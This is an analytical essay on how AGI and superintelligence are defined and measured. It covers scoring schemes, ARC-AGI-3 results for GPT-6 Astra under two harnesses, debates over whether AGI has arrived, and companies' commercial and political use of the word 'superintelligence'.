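Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice affects how close a system appears to be to AGI. GPT-5 would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, but about 49% if those three counted for only 5% each. The weights don't affect whether a system has reached AGI, because a score of 100% requires full marks in every domain.

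### Should a memory gap cap the total?

GPT-5 loses ten points because it can't store new memories, the same number it would lose for failing completely in any other domain. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could therefore mislead. They write that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited its use. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and recommend publishing the score for every domain alongside the total.

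Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should reflect the weak parts. He replaces the ordinary mean with a family of means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the domain scores, and *p* controls how much strong domains can make up for weak ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As *p* falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. As *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

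| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati uses 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point more than the current paper gives. He prefers the last row because he thinks the ordinary mean is too generous and the strictest rules hide real progress.

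A single score of zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on which number is used. With the current scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if its memory score is a millionth of full marks, but 39% if it is a hundredth. No test of memory is precise enough to tell those two apart. If GPT-5 scored 30% for memory, its geometric mean would rise to about 54%, while its ordinary mean would rise by only three points. Fourati presents this sensitivity as an advantage because it rewards fixing the worst weakness, but it also makes the total depend on whichever ability is hardest to measure.

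He also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles. This is weak support because the share of puzzles a model solves and an average across ten domains measure different things, so their closeness could be chance.

Whether missing memory should limit the total at all is harder to settle. Models can partly make up for it by rereading long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. But Morris and colleagues say that a definition of AGI should consider what a system can do, not how it does it. People also rely on notes, so a model that does a month's work well from its notes should count as able to do that work.

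A memory gap is a good reason to reject the claim that a model can replace an employee who learns on the job, but it hardly matters to a claim about the model's performance on a three-hour exam. Researchers could find out whether the workarounds are good enough by testing models on month-long jobs, but not by changing how the scores are averaged.

### Google DeepMind drops the single total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a more detailed framework from Google DeepMind. Three of its authors, including Morris, also worked on the Levels of AGI. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues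 argue that earlier efforts, such as the Hendrycks scale, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

They propose three steps:

1. Test the system on varied, private tasks that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and publish the ten results as a profile.

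This would fix many of the faults in the older human baselines. But it compares models with adults in general instead of skilled adults, which is a much lower standard for specialist work. Most adults know little law, so a model could beat the median person on legal questions and still be a worse lawyer than anyone who practises.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They admit that this can change what a test measures. For example, if a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory.

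So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. To get more tests, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests.

Another Google DeepMind team measures the unevenness directly. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with a model's score *x* on a task and the average μ and standard deviation σ of people's scores (the Altman here is Dan Altman, not OpenAI's chief executive):

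z = (x − μ) / σ

On AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average (*z* = 1.99). On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% (*z* = −1.02). The team's "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values. It was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the newer model had improved at the puzzles.

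A model that was equally bad at everything would score zero, so a low index doesn't mean the model is good. The team offers the two-task calculation only as an illustration. The comparison groups also differ, because the team treats the people in the mathematics baseline as experts.

### Where a human yardstick runs out

Percentiles stop at 100, so a system that narrowly beats the best person at every task and one that far surpasses everyone would both outperform 100% of people and be at Level 5. Levels of AGI calls this level artificial superintelligence, but a system could reach it without meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a large margin. Morris and colleagues expect that a Level 5 system might also do things no human can, such as communicate with animals. Any success at such a task beats every human, so a percentile can't distinguish a system that understands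 a few whale calls from one that can converse with whales.

Even finding the 100% mark is difficult. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the human sample, but noted that it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. The best of 10,000 people will usually beat the best of 100, so a system could lose its superhuman rating just because researchers tested more people. Their strongest example profile uses the 99th percentile instead, which may still be far below expert level in a specialist field. Surgeons make up much less than 1% of adults, so someone at the 99th percentile for surgical knowledge probably isn't a surgeon.

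A *z* value can in principle rise as high as the model's ability, but the test usually limits it. AIME has 15 questions, and a perfect score gives a *z* of only 2.5. The jaggedness team also caps values at a threshold such as 3, which it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Without a cap, a few very large leads could dominate the index, and a task that no human can do would require dividing by zero. The cap makes sense for measuring unevenness, but it removes the information needed to show that a model greatly exceeds people.

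Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their score to human-level AI. They define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and provide no scale for it. GPT-5 already gets all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that proved theorems no living mathematician could prove would also get ten.

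## GPT-6 Astra: uneven results and the claim of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that AGI had arrived.

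Astra is far more capable than GPT-4, but its results range from nearly perfect to poor. Even on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark Brockman boasted about, it received two very different scores.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they must experiment to learn what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The benchmark measures whether players finish and also how many actions they need, because a program that tries every possible move may eventually win without understanding much.

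A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it shows the model the state of the game, collects the next move and repeats until the game ends. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, which differ in what the model can carry over from one request to the next.

With the Standard harness, the model has to choose what to record in its notes. If it works out why a door opened but doesn't write that down, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It uses compaction to condense the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can still use it. The model's developer, in this case OpenAI, designs these features.

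ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Preserved reasoning may not fully explain this gap, because there should be little to preserve when reasoning is off. The fuller record of the game probably helps too.

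Astra's notes were good, but not good enough to replace that record. It invented a compact shorthand for its position and what it was carrying, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Where both harnesses led to a solution, the Provider Adapter runs still used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

After the launch, many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement. OpenAI had complained about the Standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction.

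### How Astra compares with the people who played

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

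This is a much better human comparison than most benchmarks have, and it supports calling Astra human-level at these games. It doesn't show that Astra is superhuman, because beating the median player doesn't mean beating the best one. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people collectively. The baseline leaves out anyone who failed to complete a level, so a typical participant may well have scored below 100%.

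The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it gives every model the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter harness seems a closer match for comparing Astra with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after each move. The match is still imperfect because the participants had no scratch pad, and Astra's record of earlier moves is presumably more exact than their memories.

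Astra used few actions but was expensive to run. Human participants earned $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for every game they completed, or nearly $18 per completed game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than a thousand games.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed, and what ARC Prize declined to claim

OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and said it had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". His claim of parity covers only the benchmark. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this after testing Astra and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules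 and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them.

Brockman's claim was partly a prediction. He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Earlier in 2026 he had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

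OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also said it was "sort of" here. He said people at OpenAI talk more about a continuous ramp of superintelligence.

Fortune (2026) reported that Huang credited the achievement to training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since Nvidia sells the chips. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, similarly said that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

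In March, Huang had already said that AGI had been achieved, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could build a technology business worth a billion dollars. Huang thought this was already possible, but added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) noted that few researchers accept Fridman's definition of AGI. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

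Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test that Astra could have failed. This is a bigger problem than a financial motive, which doesn't make a claim false.

### Strong and weak results side by side

| Task | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | about 500 members of the public |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | none for the same set |
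| Humanity's Last Exam, specialist questions in many subjects, with tools | 57.2% | none for the whole exam |
| Open Erdős problems, within a fixed budget | 2 of 68 | no known human solutions, but no human attempt on the same budget |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 4–8 hours | people stepped in on over half of the successful ones | no matching figure for human researchers |

TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports the FrontierMath score as OpenAI's claim. Whether the score is superhuman depends on which people it is compared with. A single mathematician would probably do much worse, because hardly anyone works in so many fields. But each problem's author already knew the answer, so the authors as a group should get nearly full marks.

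The 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is probably far beyond what any one person could score, though it looks weak next to 97.6%. Specialists wrote the questions, and someone who can answer those on her own subject may be unable to answer the rest. Whether a score is superhuman therefore depends on how hard the test is for people as well as on the percentage.

Open problems are different because nobody has the answer. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand conjectures, and most remain unsolved. Epoch AI ran Astra on 68 of them, and it solved about 3%. No mathematician was known to have solved those before. How impressive this is depends on how hard people had tried. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that AI is good at going through the many obscure Erdős problems and solving the easiest, which people hadn't bothered to do.

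Of the five, OpenAI's own research tasks most resemble a job. The figure covers only tasks on which the agents succeeded, so the share of all tasks they completed alone is lower. If they succeeded on 80 tasks out of 100, they did fewer than 40 without help. Junior researchers also ask for help, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether the figure is better or worse than human.

### How one system can be both human-level and superhuman

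R&D World quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy on the same unevenness. He observed that leading models can solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems".

Such a system can be called both human-level and superhuman without contradiction, as long as each word refers to a stated task. Astra can fill in forms at superhuman speed, play an unfamiliar game at a human level, and be worse than a competent person at noticing that a long project has gone wrong.

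Unevenness also explains why superhuman skills may not produce superhuman work. Suppose a research project has three stages, all of which must succeed. If the earlier stages have succeeded, a human researcher has an 80% chance at each stage, while an AI system has a 99% chance at the first two and 40% at the third. The human would complete the project about 51% of the time and the AI system about 39%.

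- The researcher completes the project with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.
- The AI completes it with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 39%.
- If the AI does the first two stages and the researcher the third, the probability is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 78%.

The AI is far better at two stages out of three and still worse at the whole project. The best arrangement uses both, which is consistent with OpenAI getting a lot of value from agents that regularly need help. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the chances at the next.)

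### The case that AI already has general intelligence

The most careful argument for using the term "AGI" came seven months before Astra, in a February 2026 Nature comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

They then argue that we should judge machines by the standard we apply to each other. We count individual humans as generally intelligent even though nobody knows everything or is always right, and we judge this from what people say and do, without looking inside their heads. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, "by reasonable standards", generally intelligent artificial systems now exist.

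Erika Johnson, in an article for their university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate literacy and conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would rule out nearly all humans.

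They are right that critics often demand too much. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, similarly argues that physicists don't need to make a Nobel-winning discovery to count as intelligent. But he qualifies the label, calling present AI a *jagged* general intelligence with expert-level competence at many tasks.

The weak point in Chen's argument is the phrase "almost all". Chen concedes that present models don't form their own goals, but argues that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since an oracle that speaks only when asked a question could still be intelligent. That is reasonable, though such a model might still fall short of AGI under OpenAI's charter. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

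In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out another slip. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call the objection that models have no bodies biased towards humans.

### Marcus, Maudlin and other critics

In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In principle, a gigantic table could list a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine using the table would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin thinks how a machine works is relevant evidence, so the same answers can justify calling a person intelligent but not a computer.

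This is a good objection to the claim that models *think* as people do. It is a weaker objection to the claim that their performance is "human-level", since the table would perform as well as a person. How a system works still matters for predicting what it will do on untested tasks, because a table can't answer a question it doesn't contain.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Melanie Mitchell had given a similar warning about GPT-4's exam results.

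Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is a partial answer to them, because the games were unfamiliar and Astra had to discover the rules. Marcus seems to have taken it seriously. A forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes his first reaction, that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit rules and objects that it can manipulate, and ARC Prize found Astra building such models of the games. When Astra could run code, it wrote separate programs to solve mazes, fight guards and predict patrols.

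Marcus still rejected the AGI label. His position is consistent, because a model can make a real advance in learning unfamiliar games without matching people at most other things.

Other critics would drop the term AGI. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a paper, co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which argues that evolution specialized human intelligence, so it isn't general, and that people don't notice their blind spots. The paper points out that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Its replacement term refers to AI that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important they do, and the paper proposes judging systems by how quickly they pick up new skills. This avoids arguments about a fixed list of tasks, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

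### "Superintelligence is already here, today"

The economics writer Noah Smith went further than Chen in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, which he wrote for his newsletter, Noahpinion, before Astra. Computers had superhuman speed and memory long before language models, which added roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and analysis. Smith argues that the combination can do things no human can, such as read an entire scientific literature in minutes. His argument doesn't depend on AI reasoning better than people.

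Smith accepts that AI's abilities are uneven, but thinks that people's are too. He writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent.

One of his examples is a project that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed experiments, learned from the results and chose what to try next, which cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. A commentator he quotes says the system tried 6,000 combinations per round, while a human researcher might try 20 to 30 in a good month. At 30 a month, one round would take a person almost 17 years. The system is impressive, though much of its speed comes from the laboratory's robots.

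Smith describes a system with several superhuman abilities, but he rates its scientific reasoning as only that of a fairly smart human and thinks that AI may never get much better than people at taste and judgement. The system therefore doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, or the similar one in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

Smith's comparison with animals is also weaker than it seems. Humans dominate chimpanzees because of their overall abilities, even though chimpanzees beat them at a few tasks. Smith bets that AI could defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of its own production. Those are large gaps, so the AI he calls superintelligent doesn't yet dominate people the way people dominate chimpanzees.

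A case from November 2026 also shows that AI agents can read quickly without reading well. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of signs of artificial superintelligence, included the discovery of a Maya site in the Mexican jungle. Overnight, 48 AI agents had searched images of about 1,200 square kilometres and picked out a plaza and an oval pyramid. Mexico's archaeological institute replied that it hadn't known of the site. But a 2025 paper had already mapped it, which the agents had missed in their literature review. The list now marks the entry as withdrawn.

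Smith writes in a later post on Noahpinion that AGI or superintelligence, whichever name people prefer, has certainly arrived but has changed the world surprisingly little. One explanation is that the systems can do less than either term implies.

### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. The complaint is old, and AI Myths describes the "AI effect", in which people treat a task as a mark of intelligence until a computer can do it.

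*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research consultancy Forrester, criticizes Marcus for switching standards for AGI. He had helped write the definition behind Hendrycks' percentage scale, but after Huang's announcement he turned to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thinks several of those requirements describe something more like superintelligence. The article also criticizes Huang for giving no definition.

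The charge is fair if someone promises to accept a test and then backs out when a machine passes. But changing a test can be reasonable. If a program wins at chess but can't do anything else, people have learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence, and it makes sense to look for a better test. ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark as models improved, but it said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI.

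Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, given how uneven models' abilities are. But a few such failures would rule out AGI only if AGI had to match people at *every* task, and many definitions require it to match them only at most tasks.

Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of this once technical term has become looser. A billion-dollar company that may soon collapse is a much easier target than a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and "the AGI era" is vaguer than either.

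Both sides could avoid much of this by saying beforehand what would change their minds. Marcus's ten requirements may be too demanding, but he has at least made them the terms of a bet he can lose. Brockman expects people to look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI arrived around now, but by then they may define AGI differently.

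## Companies that use superintelligence as a name and a goal

Most of the companies that adopted the word "superintelligence" from 2024 onwards used it for something they hoped to build, whereas Noah Smith applied it to systems that already existed. By autumn 2026, however, Elon Musk was also using it for a business he already ran.

### Safe Superintelligence: one product, no definition

In June 2024 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI the month before, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, the company calls superintelligence "within reach" and describes safe superintelligence, or SSI, as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap".

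The statement doesn't define "superintelligence". ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* explained it as AI systems that are smarter than humans, but didn't specify which humans, at what, or by how much. A company with only one product could be expected to define that product so that its staff can tell when it is finished.

The founders also plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead". Outsiders can't check that promise without a way to measure both capabilities and safety. However, the founders weren't selling anything under the name, so it couldn't lead customers to mistake an existing chatbot for a superintelligence.

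### Sam Altman's essays

Altman made the first of his forecasts in September 2024, when he said superintelligence could be just "a few thousand days" away (Chris Morris, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, 2024). Three thousand days from then would be December 2032.

In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He didn't explain what the true sense was, but came closest when he wrote that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people can do on their own.

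That June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and called OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else". He added that in some big sense ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it and a small change to it could have a huge effect. This is a claim about influence, and it would also be true of a much less capable chatbot with as many users.

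In December, Altman predicted in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was "almost certain" to build superintelligence within another decade. The three forecasts are compatible only because "close" can mean up to ten years away. In the same post, Altman wrote that OpenAI had an AI that does better than most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. He still put superintelligence in the future, so at that point he did not equate winning such contests with superintelligence.

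### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in 2025 as part of an overhaul of its AI unit, which it now calls Superintelligence Labs, according to Newsio's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg defends AI spending* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg set out his aim of developing superintelligence in a public letter on 30 July, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that this was "now in sight" because Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He called the improvement slow but undeniable, but gave no example or measurement of it.

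The letter doesn't define superintelligence either, but Zuckerberg did on an earnings call the same day. PYMNTS's *Meta Pours Billions Into AI While Reality Labs Bleeds Cash* quotes his definition as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". This requires more breadth than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", because a system wouldn't qualify if people stayed ahead in even one field. But it requires a smaller margin, since a tiny lead in every field would be enough.

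On the same call, Zuckerberg listed areas where AI was already changing Meta's products. New recommendation models, for instance, had increased by 5% the rate at which Instagram ads led to sales or other responses. This measured gain is useful to Meta, but it is very far from AI that surpasses people in every way.

The word "personal" refers to who directs the system. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, and he contrasted his plan with theirs. He imagined an assistant, probably in a pair of glasses, that would use detailed information about its owner to help with goals, creative projects and friendships. A much weaker system could do a good deal of that, so a user's satisfaction with the assistant would not show whether it surpasses human intelligence.

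### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft formed its superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) gives the clearest definition by any of these executives. Suleyman wrote that if AGI is the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, superintelligence is when it can go far beyond that performance. This definition specifies both the range of tasks and how far AI must surpass humans, and it is close to Bostrom's.

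Suleyman then explained that Microsoft is instead building a "humanist" version, which tends to be domain-specific and has limits on its autonomy. He thinks this makes it easier to control. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. That may well be sensible, but a deliberately narrow system lacks the breadth in Suleyman's own definition, so "humanist superintelligence" is not a kind of superintelligence in the way that a speed superintelligence is.

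Suleyman's main example is medical superintelligence, which he expected within a few years. The term names a specific field, as Bostrom's "engineering superintelligence" does. But Suleyman describes the diagnostic part as "expert level performance", which is human-level if the comparison group is experts.

The evidence he offers is stronger than that description. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of the case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a doctor has to work out what is wrong with a patient. He first puts human pass rates in the "low single digit percentages even for domain experts", but a few sentences later says human doctors "max out at about 20%". The system's lead is more than twentyfold on the first figure and about fourfold on the second. Either lead supports calling the system superhuman at these puzzles if the doctors worked under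 fair conditions, but solving printed cases is only part of medicine.

Another of his examples fits the plan badly. He wants everyone to have a "perfect and cheap AI companion" for learning, working and emotional support, which does not seem specific to any one domain.

### Alibaba's three stages

At Alibaba's conference in Hangzhou in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented AGI as only the starting point and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the endpoint. TechNode (2025) summarizes his three stages as general intelligence, autonomous action and systems that improve themselves. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI.

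Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* reports that Wu described AGI's goal as freeing people from 80% of routine work. He said ASI would surpass human intelligence and create "super scientists" and "super engineers". The AGI goal includes a number, but measuring it would require deciding which work is routine, and the number doesn't apply to ASI.

Wu also used the speech to promise more investment. Zhang (2025), in *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*, reports that he promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) Alibaba had already committed over three years. Alibaba rents out computing power, so every stage Wu described would bring it business.

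The table sets these definitions against the questions of tasks, comparison group and margin.

| Who | Tasks | Comparison group | Margin | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | not stated | not stated | not stated | "within reach" |
| Altman, 2025 | not stated, though science is a favourite example | not stated | not stated | "almost certain" by 2035 |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | all ("in every way") | "human intelligence", no further detail | any lead will do | "in sight" |
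| Suleyman, general definition | all | humans, no further detail | "far beyond" | coming years |
| Suleyman, medical version | diagnosis, with some planning and prediction | experts | none, since expert level is enough | next few years |
| Wu, 2025 | not stated | humans, no further detail | any lead will do | after AGI |

### A contract that depends on AGI

A vague term matters more in a contract than in these executives' statements. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract that restructures their partnership when AGI is achieved, according to the newsletter The Enlightened Spectator. Altman has called AGI "a very sloppy term". The partnership has included revenue sharing and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's intellectual property, The Washington Times (2025) reported, so a lot of money could depend on whether a system counts as AGI.

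Suppose an investor receives 20% of a laboratory's revenue until the laboratory reaches AGI. If revenue is $50 billion a year, declaring AGI would save the laboratory $10 billion a year at the investor's expense. The laboratory would therefore want a definition of AGI that is easy to meet, and the investor would want a strict one. If the laboratory also had the right to decide when the definition was met, it could end the payments itself, so the choice of who decides would matter as much as the definition.

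The partnership also shaped Microsoft's own plans. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, write that Suleyman faced clear limits when he joined Microsoft in March 2024 because of its deal with OpenAI. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) notes that Microsoft launched its superintelligence team after the two companies renegotiated the deal in 2025. The timing therefore has a commercial explanation and isn't evidence that Microsoft's models had suddenly come closer to superintelligence.

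### The earnings calls of autumn 2026

On their third-quarter earnings calls in 2026, Zuckerberg and Musk said "super intelligence" where they had previously said "AI", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet still said "AI". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* cites a CNBC report for this comparison and adds that the calls came shortly after President Trump ordered federal agencies to make the same change.

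Musk went furthest in applying the word to the present. SpaceX, which he also runs, now has a "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment that operates the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity. The segment brought in $7.6 billion, more than the satellite internet service Starlink, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*. Part of that sum is rent for computers, which SpaceX would earn whatever its customers used them for, so "super intelligence" here has become the name of a line of business and no longer describes a level of ability.

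Zuckerberg's wording was more ambiguous. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quotes him in late October saying that Muse, Meta's family of AI models, "is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone". That could mean that Muse is already a superintelligence or that a later version will be. Under the definition he gave the year before, the first reading would require Muse to surpass human intelligence in every way, and even the leading models are too uneven for that. The second reading repeats the earlier forecast and adds only the name of a product.

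Microsoft has a superintelligence team and still talks to shareholders about "AI". The two uses are consistent because "superintelligence" refers to a research goal, while "AI" refers to what the company sells today.

### Marketing, recruitment, politics or belief

Politics best explains the change in autumn 2026, at least for Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that after the order Musk said his AI company, SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI. Huang spoke of putting "advanced Super Intelligence" in the hands of American scientists, which Asianet Newsable's *MAG 7 Voices* took as an echo of the administration's branding. Trump had also announced that the White House would treat anyone who still said "AI" as an enemy, according to cash.ch's *Trump will Bezeichnung KI in US-Dokumenten verbieten*.

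Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang had reasons to stay on good terms with him. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that each called the White House in September to oppose AI regulation, and that a proposed federal oversight body then quietly disappeared. This shows a motive and suggestive timing, but it doesn't show that any of the three changed his vocabulary in return for something.

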